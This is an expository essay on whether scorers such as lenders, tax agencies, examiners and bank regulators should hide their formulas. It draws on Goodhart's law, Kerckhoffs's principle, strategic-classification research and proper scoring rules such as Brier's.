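# Secret scoring formulas and measurements that still work when everyone knows the method

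## Two ways to protect a measurement from those it measures

Lenders, tax agencies, search engines, schools and AI laboratories all score others, and those they score usually benefit from a better score. That gives people a reason to learn how the score is calculated and use that knowledge to raise it, after which the score may no longer measure what it used to. One way to protect the score is to hide the method, as tax agencies, search engines and credit bureaus do to varying degrees. The other is to find a method that still works when everyone knows it, as cryptographers and designers of auctions and forecasting contests try to do.

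Consumer credit offers a simple case. In 2002 J. P. Martin, an executive at the retailer Canadian Tire, which also issued a credit card, analysed almost everything the company had recorded about its cardholders' transactions in the previous year. The journalist Charles Duhigg told the story in 2009. According to the extract in Mother Jones' *America's Most Hated Industry* (2009), people who bought cheap, generic motor oil were much more likely to miss a card payment than people who bought an expensive brand. A longer extract at TeachPrivacy adds that buyers of the felt pads that stop chair legs from scratching the floor almost never missed one. The evidence for these details is thin. *Making predictions using credit card data*, a blog post from the same week, reports finding only one other source on Martin's work, which was as vague as Duhigg's article. But the pattern is plausible, and the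 problem it creates for a lender does not depend on the exact figures.

Suppose a lender finds that people who buy felt pads are more likely to repay their loans, and starts to count the purchase in an applicant's favour. The lender is the measurer, the applicant is the subject, and the procedure that turns purchases into a decision is the scoring formula. Suppose also that 200 of 1,000 applicants buy felt pads and 2% of those default, while 10% of the other 800 default. The lender then announces the rule, and the other 800 each spend a few dollars on a packet. Nobody's finances have changed, so the same 84 people default. But all 1,000 applicants have now bought felt pads, and their default rate is 8.4%, so the lender can no longer use the purchase to separate good risks from bad ones.

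Those 800 applicants gamed the formula by changing its inputs without changing the quality that the lender wanted to measure. If the lender had announced that it counts existing debt, and applicants had responded by paying some of it off, their scores would have risen because they had become safer borrowers, which is improvement. The difference depends on whether the feature helps cause the quality or only accompanies it, not on whether the act is worthwhile in itself. Duhigg's account also lists carbon-monoxide monitors among the purchases of reliable payers. Buying one makes a house safer, but buying one to get a loan is still gaming. Some acts are hard to classify even with full information. An applicant who pays every bill on time for six months in order to qualify has improved if the habit lasts, but has gamed the formula if it ends once the loan is paid out.

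The general pattern is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, he wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ..." He was thinking of the relations between the money supply and other economic quantities, which had looked stable until the authorities tried to use them to guide policy. The popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about the auditing of British universities. Goodhart was more careful, writing only that a regularity *tends* to collapse. How far it does so depends on how easily subjects can change the measured feature and how much they gain by it. Neither version requires subjects to know the formula. They only have to respond to what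 brings rewards, which secrecy makes harder but not impossible.

So the lender has to decide whether to keep its formula secret. Secrecy keeps felt-pad purchases informative, but it also prevents applicants from learning what they could honestly improve, and it leaves someone turned down over a bottle of motor oil with no way to object. The same choice arises on a much larger scale in Kenya, where phone-based lenders score applicants on how they use their phones. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) cites an estimate that 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time of its field study.

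### What a measurer can withhold

"Keeping the test secret" can mean at least five things, and a leak does different damage in each case.

| What the measurer withholds | Example | What happens after a leak |
|---|---|---|
| The scoring formula | Which purchases count for or against a borrower | Subjects aim at those features until the lender finds others that predict as well |
| The test items | The questions in a school examination | The examiner has to write new questions |
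| The draw of who is tested | Which tax returns an agency will audit at random | The agency draws again |
| The time of the test | The date of a restaurant's hygiene inspection | The inspector picks another date |
| The subject's own score | The points behind a refused loan | Subjects can work out which changes raise the score |

These secrets also have different effects on people who never learn them. A restaurant owner who knows the hygiene rules but not the inspection date has to keep the kitchen clean every day, and a pupil who knows the syllabus but not the exam questions has to study all of it. Secrecy pushes them to improve because they know what the measurer wants but not where or when the measurer will look. A secret formula gives an applicant no such push, because the applicant does not know what to improve and may guess wrong.

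Withholding the subject's own score mainly protects the other secrets, such as the formula. Applicants who saw an exact score after every purchase could reconstruct the formula by changing one thing at a time, but they would learn very little if they heard only yes or no once a year.

Several of these secrets are compatible with full disclosure, under which the subject knows the whole method but not the results of future random draws. A tax agency can publish its exact procedure for picking returns at random, including the software, without revealing whose return will be picked. Test items are also compatible if the examiner generates new ones by a published random procedure, but not if the examiner reuses a fixed secret list, because that list is part of the method.

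### Kerckhoffs's principle

Military cryptographers worked out long ago which secrets they could safely depend on. In January 1883, the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements in *La cryptographie militaire* for a cipher that an army could use over a long period. The second and most famous is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble. The third is that the sender and receiver should be able to remember the key, the small piece of information they share, without written notes and change it at will. Of the other four, one is that the cipher must be unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically, and three concern convenience (use with the telegraph, portability and ease of use).

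He meant that the tables, codebooks and devices should not need to be secret. The French army of his day relied on a codebook, and he pointed out that a book in many hands was at risk in every engagement, even if no officer was a traitor. Commanders who understood this kept the cipher to themselves, so most of the army had none. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could freely copy.

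The modern statement is that a system should stay secure when the adversary knows everything about it except a replaceable key. Claude Shannon gave this mathematical form in 1949 in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. He defined a secrecy system as a family of transformations *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₘ, each of which turns a message *M* into a cryptogram *E* = *T*ᵢ*M*. The key is the index *i*, which the sender picks with known probabilities. Shannon then assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning that the enemy knows the family and the probabilities but not *i*. He gave two reasons for assuming this even though real codebreakers often know less. If the enemy is unsure which of three types of cipher is in use, one can treat the type as part of the key and give each type a probability. The assumption is also pessimistic and therefore safe, but "in the long run realistic",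 since a designer must expect the enemy to find the system out eventually.

By this definition, a system with only one key has no secrecy, because the enemy knows everything the receiver knows. The protection comes entirely from the enemy not knowing which of the possible keys the sender chose. It weakens as the enemy intercepts more text, because fewer keys remain plausible. A cipher that swaps each letter for another has 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, yet Shannon estimated that about 30 letters of intercepted English are enough to leave one plausible solution. His general approximation for this length is *H*(*K*)/*D*, where *H*(*K*) measures the size of the set of keys and *D* measures how predictable the language is.

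*Security by Obscurity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, gives two reasons to rely on a secret key rather than a secret method. First, people can easily use different keys at different times and places, which limits the damage if one is lost, whereas a method is hard to vary. Second, if a key is generated at random, its owner can calculate how much work an adversary would need to guess it, but nobody can make that calculation for a method. A key is also short, which makes it easier to guard and to pass on. Kerckhoffs considered the freedom to change keys essential, but warned that an army cannot count on being able to change them during the upheavals of a long campaign.

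### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

The list of names drawn for a random audit works like a cryptographic key. The agency can announce that it audits 2% of returns at random without helping anyone avoid selection, and if the list leaks, it can easily draw a new one. This protects the agency's estimate of how much people evade, but does not by itself deter evasion. A taxpayer who would save *T* by evading, and who would pay the tax plus a penalty *F* if audited, comes out ahead on average whenever (1 − *p*)*T* is greater than *pF*, where *p* is the chance of an audit. At 2%, the penalty has to exceed 49 times the tax for evasion to lose money on average.

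Tax agencies therefore also want to aim their audits at the returns most likely to be wrong, and for that they need a formula that records which traits predict evasion. Such a formula makes a poor key. The traits that predict evasion are not chosen at random, so an outsider with similar data would arrive at much the same list. In Shannon's terms, there are few possible keys, and an adversary can tell in advance which are likely. The formula is also hard to replace. If borrowers learn that a lender uses felt pads to predict repayment, the lender cannot pick a new predictor at random. It has to discover another fact about its borrowers that predicts as well, and there may not be one.

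A measurer can get some of the protection of a secret key by holding several formulas and choosing among them at random. This reduces accuracy, because the measurer will sometimes use a weaker formula. Test items fall between keys and formulas in how easily they can be replaced. New arithmetic problems take almost no effort to write, while a new set of good medical questions takes experts months.

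Scoring also differs from cryptography in a deeper way, because a person who learns a scoring formula can change the data that go into it, while a codebreaker who learns a cipher's method wants to read the message and can't change what the sender meant. Such changes are sometimes welcome, as when a borrower pays off debt, and cryptography has no equivalent.

### When hiding a method helps

A measurer without a key may still benefit from hiding the method. Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton administration, asked in a 2004 article when disclosure helps security. Computer experts say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. According to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire reconciled these views by weighing two effects of publication. It may help attackers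 by revealing a weakness they would have missed, and it may help defenders by teaching them a repair or alerting more of them to the problem. Secrecy suits the military case, where publication helps attackers a lot and defenders little, while openness suits widely used software, where attackers will find the weakness anyway and many outsiders can help fix it.

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an earlier draft of the argument, identifies three things that determine how much attackers gain: whether they attack more than once, whether they learn from each attempt, and whether they tell one another. In Swire's example, a pit covered with leaves catches the first trespasser, but the second walks around it. A hidden camera keeps working much longer, because a trespasser can come and go without learning that it was there.

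The same three conditions apply to scoring. Taxpayers file once a year and may never find out why they were audited, so the selection formula can stay secret. A website's owner can change a page, look up its new rank and try again with almost no effort. Communication matters as much as repetition. No single loan applicant could detect the felt-pad rule, but an adviser with many clients probably could, as could an online forum where 10,000 applicants compare purchases and outcomes. Publishing the formula helps the defender, here the measurer, when outsiders are likely to report errors in it, but does little when they only want a higher score.

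Swire's model sorts cases but calculates nothing, since its variables take only the values high and low, as Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) observed in an otherwise admiring review. Princeton CITP's post objected that the opposition is partly false, because cryptographers also keep secrets but are choosier about which ones; a navy hides a troopship's route because it has no way to encrypt a ship. Swire's own draft contains a trick that a cryptographer would recognise. If the defender fills in the old pits and digs new ones at random between attacks, a map from an earlier attack is useless and every attack is again a first attack. This works because the defender can dig anywhere, but a lender cannot choose which purchases are linked to repayment.

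### Procedures that need no secret

In some settings, a measurement can be designed so that subjects who know the method have no reason to misreport. The standard example is a sealed-bid auction, analysed by the economist William Vickrey in 1961, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to a bidder. If she bids $120 instead of $100, this changes the result only when the best rival bid is between $100 and $120, and then she pays more than the painting is worth to her. If she bids $80, this changes the result only when the best rival bid is between $80 and $100, and then she loses a painting she could have bought for less than its worth to her. A bid of $100 is therefore at least as good as any other, whatever her rivals bid. A procedure is incentive-compatible if informed subjects do best by answering truthfully. Proper scoring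 rules play a similar role for probability forecasts. For the auction to work this way, the bidders must not collude or have outside stakes (anything to gain or lose from the bid apart from the auction itself), and the seller must be honest, since a seller who saw the $100 bid could plant a false one at $99 to raise the price she pays.

The auction works because bidders know what the painting is worth to them, and the rules make bidding that amount their best strategy. A lender wants to know how likely a borrower is to repay, which the borrower may not know either. The closest the lender can come to the auction is to count only features that applicants can hardly change except by becoming safer borrowers, such as the amount they already owe. It could publish that formula with little risk of applicants gaming it, but it would have to stop counting purchases such as felt pads and would lose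 some accuracy.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how much accuracy is lost and whether secrecy would have saved it. Mathematical models, especially in strategic classification, which studies decision rules whose subjects change their features in response, can show that hiding a formula must help or hurt under stated assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of telling people the formula. In the Kenyan study, researchers built an app that resembled those of the phone-based lenders and used it to decide cash payments to 1,557 people. Such experiments, however, give subjects less time and smaller stakes than a real market does. The record of tax audits, search ranking and credit scoring covers real stakes over decades, but it seldom includes a comparison group, and outsiders can hardly judge a formula they are not allowed to see. In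 tests of AI systems, an examiner can give identical copies of a model the old questions and new ones of matched difficulty, with no memory of the first test affecting the second. This is nearly impossible with people, but the results may not apply to borrowers or taxpayers.

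## Models of what happens when the formula is hidden

Economists who have modelled whether to hide a scoring formula have mostly found reasons for the measurer to keep something secret, while several computer scientists have found that secrecy adds to the measurer's errors. These findings are compatible because the models make different assumptions about subjects. In the economic models, subjects know the odds they face, and the measurer can predict how they will respond. In the computer scientists' models, subjects guess at the formula, often wrongly, and the measurer doesn't know what they have guessed.

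### Secret exam topics and hidden speed patrols

The case for secrecy is easiest to see in an exam. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, the economist Edward Lazear (2006) asked whether schools should announce what a test will cover, and compared the problem to deterring drivers from speeding. Suppose a course has 100 topics, the examiner will test 30 of them, and a student earns a reward of 10 for each tested topic she knows. If the choice of topics is secret and all are equally likely, learning one is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average. A quick student who values the time and effort of learning a topic at 2 will learn all 100, while a slow student who values it at 4 will learn none. If the examiner announces the 30 topics, each of them is worth 10 and the rest are worth nothing, so both students learn exactly those 30.

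Secrecy therefore raises the quick student from 30 topics to 100 and lowers the slow one from 30 to zero. In a mixed class, it increases average learning if more than 30% of the students are quick. Lazear concluded that incentives need to be concentrated for people who find the task hard, which for slow learners means announcing exactly what the test requires.

The same arithmetic applies to police who can patrol 30 of 100 miles of road and who fine drivers 10 for each patrolled mile on which they speed. If the patrols are hidden, the expected fine is 3 a mile, so drivers who gain 2 a mile from speeding obey the limit everywhere, while drivers who gain 4 speed everywhere. If the police announce the locations, everyone slows down for those 30 miles. With only 10 patrolled miles, the expected fine under hidden patrols falls to 1 a mile, which deters neither group, so the police would do better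 to announce where the patrols are.

An examiner could also get the slow student to study secret topics by raising the reward. At 14 per tested topic, each secret topic is worth an expected 4.2 to her, and she learns all 100. The examiner has to pay at least 13.3 for each of the 30 tested topics, or 400 in total, whereas announcing 30 topics and paying 4 for each costs 120. Both cost 4 per topic learned, so secrecy gets a slow student to learn more only if the examiner pays more in total.

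An examiner can disclose the whole method and still keep the exam topics secret by drawing them at random after the students have finished studying. Hiding a lending formula does not have the same good effect, because an applicant who is unsure which purchases count may buy everything that might.

### Deliberately vague incentives

The argument for unpredictable tests is much older than Lazear. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace it to Jeremy Bentham, who made it in 1830 about civil service examinations. They also describe how some American law schools gamed the U.S. News ranking after the magazine published its weights, which included 25% for selectivity and 20% for graduates' success in finding jobs. These schools cut the number of full-time students, which raised the median test score of those who remained, and created make-work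 jobs for their own graduates.

In the model, an employee has two tasks. The employer wants effort on both, but only the employee knows which is easier for him. Suppose a hospital manager has ten hours to divide between shortening waiting lists and preventing infections, and each hour on either produces one unit of measured performance. If the hospital's funder pays 5 per unit for both, every division of the time earns 50, so the manager spends all ten hours on whichever task is easier. If the funder instead promises to toss a coin afterwards and pay 9 per unit for one task and 1 for the other, ten hours on a single task earn either 90 or 10, while five hours on each earn 50 for certain. The average payment is the same, so a manager who dislikes risk will divide the time more evenly.

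Ederer and colleagues prove that, when pay rises in proportion to measured performance at published rates, no scheme can get both types of employee to work on both tasks, even if the employer offers a menu of contracts and lets each employee choose. The coin toss can, but an employee who prefers one task will usually not balance his effort perfectly, so he still bears some risk, and the employer has to pay him more to accept it. The coin toss therefore does worse than some published scheme if the employee has no private information, if he does not dislike risk enough to hedge, or if the employer does not care enough about balance. It does better than every published scheme when, for example, the employee only slightly prefers one task, or when he strongly dislikes risk and the measurements are accurate.

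Here too, the employer can publish the whole procedure except the result of a draw that has not yet happened. A funder that keeps secret how it weighs waiting lists against infections may get the same benefit, but only while managers think both are about equally likely to matter. If a rumour spreads that waiting lists count for more, managers no longer have a reason to hedge.

### A regulator that hides its model

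Bank regulators who run stress tests face a harder choice, because they can hide part of the formula. The regulator uses a model to estimate how a bank would fare in a crisis, and makes a bank that falls short reduce its risk. The Federal Reserve has had to decide whether to show banks the model before the test. Leitner and Williams (2020), in the working paper *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, analysed a simplified version of this decision in which a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis. The regulator has only a noisy estimate from its model, and passes the bank if the estimate is above a pass mark.

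In one example, the safe asset always pays $1, while the risky asset pays $2 in normal times and an amount *ω*, between $0 and $1, in a crisis. A bank that holds the risky asset in a crisis also causes a loss to the rest of society. Suppose the chance of a crisis is 10% and the loss is $8.50. Choosing the risky asset over the safe one gains the bank 0.9 × 2 + 0.1*ω* − 1 = 0.8 + 0.1*ω* on average, so it always prefers the risky asset. The expected loss to the rest of society is 0.1 × 8.5 = 0.85, so society as a whole benefits only if *ω* is above 0.5.

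If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank buys the risky asset whenever the estimate is above the pass mark, even if it knows that *ω* is close to zero. This is gaming, since the bank passes without being safe. If the regulator hides the estimate, the bank compares its gain *u* with the cost *c* of failing the test, and buys only if its chance of passing is at least *c*/(*u* + *c*). Suppose *c* is 0.85. For an asset with *ω* = 0.5, *u* is also 0.85, so the bank needs a 50% chance of passing. Assets with a higher *ω* are more likely to pass, so the regulator can set the pass mark at the level where an asset with *ω* = 0.5 passes half the time. The bank will then buy the assets that are good for society and avoid the rest, even though the regulator never learns *ω*.

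Fear of failing can make the bank too cautious. If failing costs it 2.55 instead of 0.85, it will hold an asset only if it has at least a 75% chance of passing, so it will avoid some assets that society would want it to hold. The regulator can correct this by making the test easier. Leitner and Williams prove that hiding the estimate is always better than revealing it if the regulator is free to choose the best pass mark for each policy.

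An intermediate policy can do better still. Suppose failing costs the bank only 0.1. The bank will then buy an asset with *ω* = 0.5 whenever its chance of passing is above about 11%. To deter it, the regulator would have to set a pass mark so high that many good assets failed too. The regulator can instead tell the bank when the estimate is very high and otherwise say nothing. Silence is then bad news, which makes the bank more careful. But a bank that hears good news will buy the asset whatever *ω* is. Leitner and Williams (2023) say in the published version of *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* that some disclosure may be best when banks have a strong appetite for risk or when capital shortfalls do little damage.

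Leitner and Williams's case for secrecy depends on two abilities that a real regulator may lack. The regulator must be able to keep its promise to fail banks below the pass mark, including some whose estimates suggest that their assets are worth holding. It must also be able to tailor the pass mark to each bank. Leitner and Williams find that revealing the estimate is better than hiding it if banks differ enough and all face the same mark. They also assume an unusually well-informed bank, which knows the pass mark and how accurate the regulator's model is. The bank can therefore calculate its chance of passing, and the regulator can predict what the bank will do.

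### When subjects guess wrong

Loan applicants rarely know their chances precisely, and what they do depends on what they believe about the formula. Research on this behavior usually starts from the model in "Strategic Classification", a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and three colleagues. The measurer publishes a classifier *f*, which accepts or rejects each person based on features *x*. A person can change those features at a cost, and does so if the change turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than acceptance is worth. The model assumes that these changes don't affect whether the person is truly qualified, written *h*(*x*), so every change is gaming. The measurer's error is the share of people for whom *f*(Δ(*x*)) differs from *h*(*x*), where Δ(*x*) is the person's features after any change. The measurer looks for the classifier that minimizes this error, given that everyone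 will respond to it.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when the measurer designs its classifier in this way and then hides it. People still try to game the classifier, but they have to estimate its rule from other people's features and results. The "price of opacity" is the measurer's error when people respond to their estimate minus its error when they respond to the true rule. If this difference is positive, the measurer would have made fewer errors by publishing the rule.

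Hiding the formula can cause many more errors even when people's estimates of it are only slightly off. Suppose scores follow a standard normal distribution, people above 0 are qualified, and anyone is willing to raise their score by up to 2 in order to pass. A lender that published a cutoff of 0 would also accept the unqualified people between −2 and 0, who make up about 48% of the population. If it published a cutoff of 2 instead, everyone between 0 and 2 would raise their score to 2 and pass, and nobody below 0 would be willing to raise theirs enough. The lender would make no errors, although nearly all qualified people would have to raise their scores to pass. The table shows what happens if the lender keeps the cutoff at 2 but hides it.

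| Cutoff people believe in | What they do | Qualified people the lender rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | People from −0.1 to 1.9 move to 1.9; people from 1.9 to 2 stay where they are, thinking they pass | Everyone from 0 to 2, about 48% of the population |
| 2 | People from 0 to 2 move to 2 | None |
| 2.1 | People from 0.1 to 2.1 move to 2.1; people from 0 to 0.1 stay where they are, thinking the cutoff is out of reach | Everyone from 0 to 0.1, about 4% of the population |

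Before anyone games the formula, cutoffs of 1.9 and 2 give different results for only about 0.6% of people. The error then grows to 48% because people who game a cutoff all stop at the same point, which here is just below the true cutoff. The lender cannot correct for this because it does not know what people believe the cutoff is, and Ghalme and colleagues make the same point about firms that hide their formulas from users.

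The figure of 48% depends on everyone making the same mistake. If half the population thought the cutoff was 1.9 and the other half thought it was 2.1, the lender would wrongly reject about 26%. The figure also depends on people aiming exactly at the cutoff they believe in. If people who thought it was 1.9 aimed 0.1 higher to be safe, everyone from 0 to 2 would end up at 2 and the lender would make no errors. People who know they are guessing would probably leave a margin, though it would have to be at least as large as their mistake.

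Ghalme and colleagues also ran a simulation in which each person separately estimated the formula from a random sample of other people's results. With very small samples, hiding the formula raised the classifier's error rate by about 50 percentage points. The increase fell to about 30 points with samples of around 100 and then stayed there, although the estimates were already nearly exact with about 30 examples. Letting people make different mistakes therefore reduced the added error but left it large.

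They also proved that secrecy increases the error rate whenever the share of people whose results it changes is more than twice the published rule's error rate. Suppose the published rule is wrong about 5% of people and secrecy changes the result for 12%. At most 5 of those 12 points can be corrections, because the published rule made only 5 points of errors. The other 7 or more must be new errors, so the error rate rises by at least 2 points. In the example with the cutoff of 2, the published rule makes no errors, so secrecy increases the error rate if it changes anyone's result.

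### A simulation with loan data

To test the effect on more realistic data, Ghalme and colleagues used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where individuals lend to one another. They trained a classifier on six features that a borrower could change, such as available credit, the amount requested and the number of credit inquiries, and simulated how borrowers would change them. An ordinary classifier was 84% accurate on borrowers who changed nothing, and the classifier designed to withstand gaming did about as well when borrowers knew the rule. When borrowers had to estimate the rule from a few examples, its accuracy was about 9 points lower. It was still about 4 points lower when each borrower saw 4,096 examples.

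Secrecy also hurt some borrowers more than others. When applicants had few examples to learn from, the hidden rule refused roughly half of the creditworthy applicants it would have approved if they had known the rule. Prosper also recorded which users were friends, so the researchers could simulate what each user would learn from their friends. One woman would have been approved on her true features, but all but one of her friends had been refused. She drew the wrong conclusion about the rule, changed her features and was refused too. Well-connected borrowers made fewer such mistakes.

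These results are less realistic than the data behind them. An algorithm, not the borrowers, chose every change. "Creditworthy" means that Prosper had graded the request B or better, so the classifier was learning to predict Prosper's secret score, and nobody checked its decisions against repayment. The sample included only requests that had attracted enough money to go ahead. The simulation shows that the effect does not depend on a normal distribution, but not how many points a real lender would lose.

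### Learning a rule while hiding it

A measurer often has to improve its formula using what it learns from people it has already scored. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) found in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* that secrecy can make this harder too. In their model, people arrive one at a time, and the measurer classifies each person and then finds out whether it was right. If it hides the current rule, people respond to a weighted average of earlier rules, much as university applicants look at previous years' cutoffs. Each step back in time multiplies a rule's weight by *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, so older rules count for more when *γ* is high.

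Hiding each rule instead of publishing it can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by up to about *k*/(1 − *γ*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here *k* is the largest number of different starting profiles that people can change into the same final profile. If *γ* is 0.9, for example, 1/(1 − *γ*) is 10. Shao and colleagues show that, under some conditions, each factor is unavoidable for measurers that do not randomise, but they do not show that both are unavoidable at once.

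The factor *k* comes from lost information. A person who knows the rule and sees that she cannot pass has no reason to change anything, so the measurer sees her true features. If the rule is secret and she has to guess, she may change them anyway. The measurer then sees a profile that could have come from any of *k* starting points, and it learns less from its mistake. Pointless changes cause this loss, so the same factor appears with a published rule if people who cannot pass still change their features.

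These results are for the worst case, in which an adversary chooses who arrives. The model also assumes that some rule would classify everyone correctly once they had responded to it. A measurer that started with this rule and never changed it would make no mistakes once people had seen it in use, so the extra mistakes come from measurers that are still learning. A tax agency that revises its formula every year is closer to this case than a lender that has used the same scorecard for a decade.

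Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, studied a measurer that picks one of several classifiers at random for each person. If it shows people the chosen classifier before they respond, it can bring its average number of mistakes close to that of the best single rule. If it makes the draw only after they respond, it cannot guarantee this. In Lazear's model, by contrast, an examiner wants to hide the exam topics until students have studied, since they will study everything only if they do not know which topics will come up. The models probably differ because studying is improvement, which the examiner wants students to spread widely. In Ahmadi, Blum and Yang's model all changes are gaming, and uncertainty only makes people's features harder to interpret.

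### When hiding the formula reduces errors

These results against secrecy all assume that people who don't know the rule will still try to game it. *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2016) instead assumes that they report truthfully. In one of its examples, a school predicts pupils' success from the number of books in their homes, which works until parents find out and buy more books. The paper defines the price of transparency as the measurer's error when people know the algorithm and misreport, divided by the error when the algorithm is hidden and everyone reports truthfully. Because of the honesty assumption, this ratio can never be below 1, so secrecy can never do worse than transparency in this model.

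In the example with the normal distribution, if hiding the rule stopped everyone from changing their score, the lender could use a secret cutoff of 0 and make no errors, and qualified people would no longer have to reach 2. If everyone believed the cutoff was 1.9 and the lender knew it, the lender could use 1.9 as well. It would then accept everyone with an original score of at least −0.1 and be wrong about only 4% of the population instead of 48%. The price of opacity compares publishing a rule with hiding the same rule, so it leaves out what a measurer could gain by hiding a different rule. Ghalme and colleagues prove that a measurer that knows how people will respond to a hidden rule can, with enough data, learn a rule that is close to the best for that response.

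Hiding a rule can also reduce the measurer's errors even when the rule itself stays the same (a negative price of opacity). Ghalme and colleagues found this in a simulated population that combined two normal distributions, and the benefit persisted as people's estimates of the rule improved. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, only people with at least 1.9 are qualified, and anyone will raise their score by up to 1 point if that guarantees acceptance. The best public cutoff is the maximum score of 2, but everyone who starts at 1 or above can reach it, so the measurer classifies only 55% of people correctly.

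Now suppose the cutoff is 2, but people think there is a 90% chance that it is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2. Someone with a score of 1.5 will move to 1.8 and stop, because the extra 10% chance isn't worth raising the score another 0.2. Going all the way to 2 is worthwhile only for people who already have at least 1.9. They are exactly the qualified people, so the measurer makes no errors. But this works only if people hold just the right false belief, and later applicants would stop believing it if they heard that everyone who stopped at 1.8 was rejected. The public rule also does so badly only because scores end at 2. If they went higher, the measurer could publish a cutoff of 2.9 and make no errors either.

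A positive price of opacity does not always mean that the measurer is worse off. Ghalme and colleagues show that, in their model, the only people whose results change under secrecy are those who would have passed if the same rule had been published and who now fail. Suppose that hiding a rule makes a lender reject 8 more good applicants and 4 more bad ones out of every 100. The error rate rises by 4 points, which is the price of opacity. But if a good loan earns $500 and a bad one loses $5,000, the lender gives up $4,000 and saves $20,000, while the 8 good applicants lose loans they would have received. The lender therefore has reason to keep its formula secret even though publishing it would make its decisions more accurate.

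These examples can't show how wrong people's beliefs usually are, how much margin people leave, or how many respond at all. Researchers have to find that out by observing people, as they did in the Kenyan field experiment. Most of the models also give subjects a fixed amount of information. But someone who can take the same test repeatedly, as AI developers often can, learns more from every score.

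### Public formulas that give less weight to what is easy to fake

A measurer that publishes its formula can also design it so that gaming does less harm. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2022), by Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik, shows why the measurer should often rely on a feature less than the data seem to justify. Suppose a lender wants to estimate a quality *η*, and some feature *x* would equal *η* if nobody gamed it. The lender publishes the weight *β* it will put on *x*. A higher weight gives people more reason to inflate *x*, but they differ in their ability to do so, *g*. The lender therefore sees *x* = *η* + *βg*, and it estimates *η* as *βx* plus a constant.

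Suppose *η* and *g* each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated. With the best constant, the average squared error is (1 − *β*)² + *β*⁴. The first term comes from using too little of the information in the feature, and the second comes from the gaming that the weight encourages. A weight of 1 would be right if nobody gamed the feature, but with gaming it gives an error of 1, which is no better than ignoring the feature. A lender that keeps re-estimating the weight from the data it receives will settle at about 0.68, with an error of 0.32. The error is lowest at a weight of about 0.59, where it is 0.29.

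To get this benefit, the lender has to stick to its published weight. Once people have responded to a weight of 0.59, the weight that best fits their data is about 0.74, so the lender will be tempted to switch. If people expect it to switch, they will inflate the feature more, and the benefit disappears. The remaining error also depends on some people being better at gaming than others. If everyone inflated the feature by the same amount, the lender could simply subtract it, much as the cutoff of 2 allowed for the 2 points that everyone could move up.

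In *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2025), Ian Ball extended the argument to scores that combine several features. The most accurate formula gives some features less weight than their predictive value warrants, to discourage people from distorting them, and gives others more so that the score stays right on average. Lenders who could see the individual features would be tempted to change these weights. Ball found that a separate company can prevent this by calculating the score and giving lenders only the total. Applicants can still know the whole formula, because the company only has to hide the individual features from lenders.

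Felt pads and existing debt are easy cases for a lender setting weights this way, but most features are less clear-cut. The lender needs to know what each feature costs to fake and how much that cost varies from person to person. The researchers in Kenya tried to measure both directly.

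## Rules under which honesty pays even when everyone knows them

A lender can publish its formula if it gives less weight to easily faked features, but the formula then loses some accuracy. A measurer can sometimes avoid this loss when it wants to know what people believe, rather than what they own or have done. Forecasting is the best-understood case, because forecasters can state any belief without effort and later events show how good their forecasts were.

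### Grading a forecast

Suppose a forecaster has to announce the probability *q* that it will rain tomorrow. The measurer then records the outcome as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and charges her the square of the difference between *q* and the outcome. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed this quadratic rule in 1950. If she believes that the chance of rain is *p*, her expected penalty is

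*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

She can't change *p*(1 − *p*), which comes from the uncertainty of the weather, and the only way she can reduce (*q* − *p*)² to zero is to report exactly what she believes. The table shows what a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.8 should expect under this rule and two others.

| Report | Quadratic penalty | Absolute error | Logarithmic penalty |
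|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 (the truth) | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 0.196 | 0.206 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Infinite |

Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who misstates her probability by 0.1 lowers her expected score by only 0.01, and misstating it by 0.01 lowers the score by 0.0001. Her expected score is highest when she reports honestly, but a report close to the truth does almost as well.

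Under absolute error, her penalty is the plain difference between *q* and the outcome. The expected penalty is then *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*q*, a straight line in *q*, so anyone who thinks rain is more likely than not does best to claim that it is certain. Under the logarithmic rule, her penalty is −ln of the probability she gave to what happened. This rule is proper, like the quadratic rule, but it penalizes overconfidence much more severely, and a forecaster who calls something impossible receives an infinite penalty if it happens.

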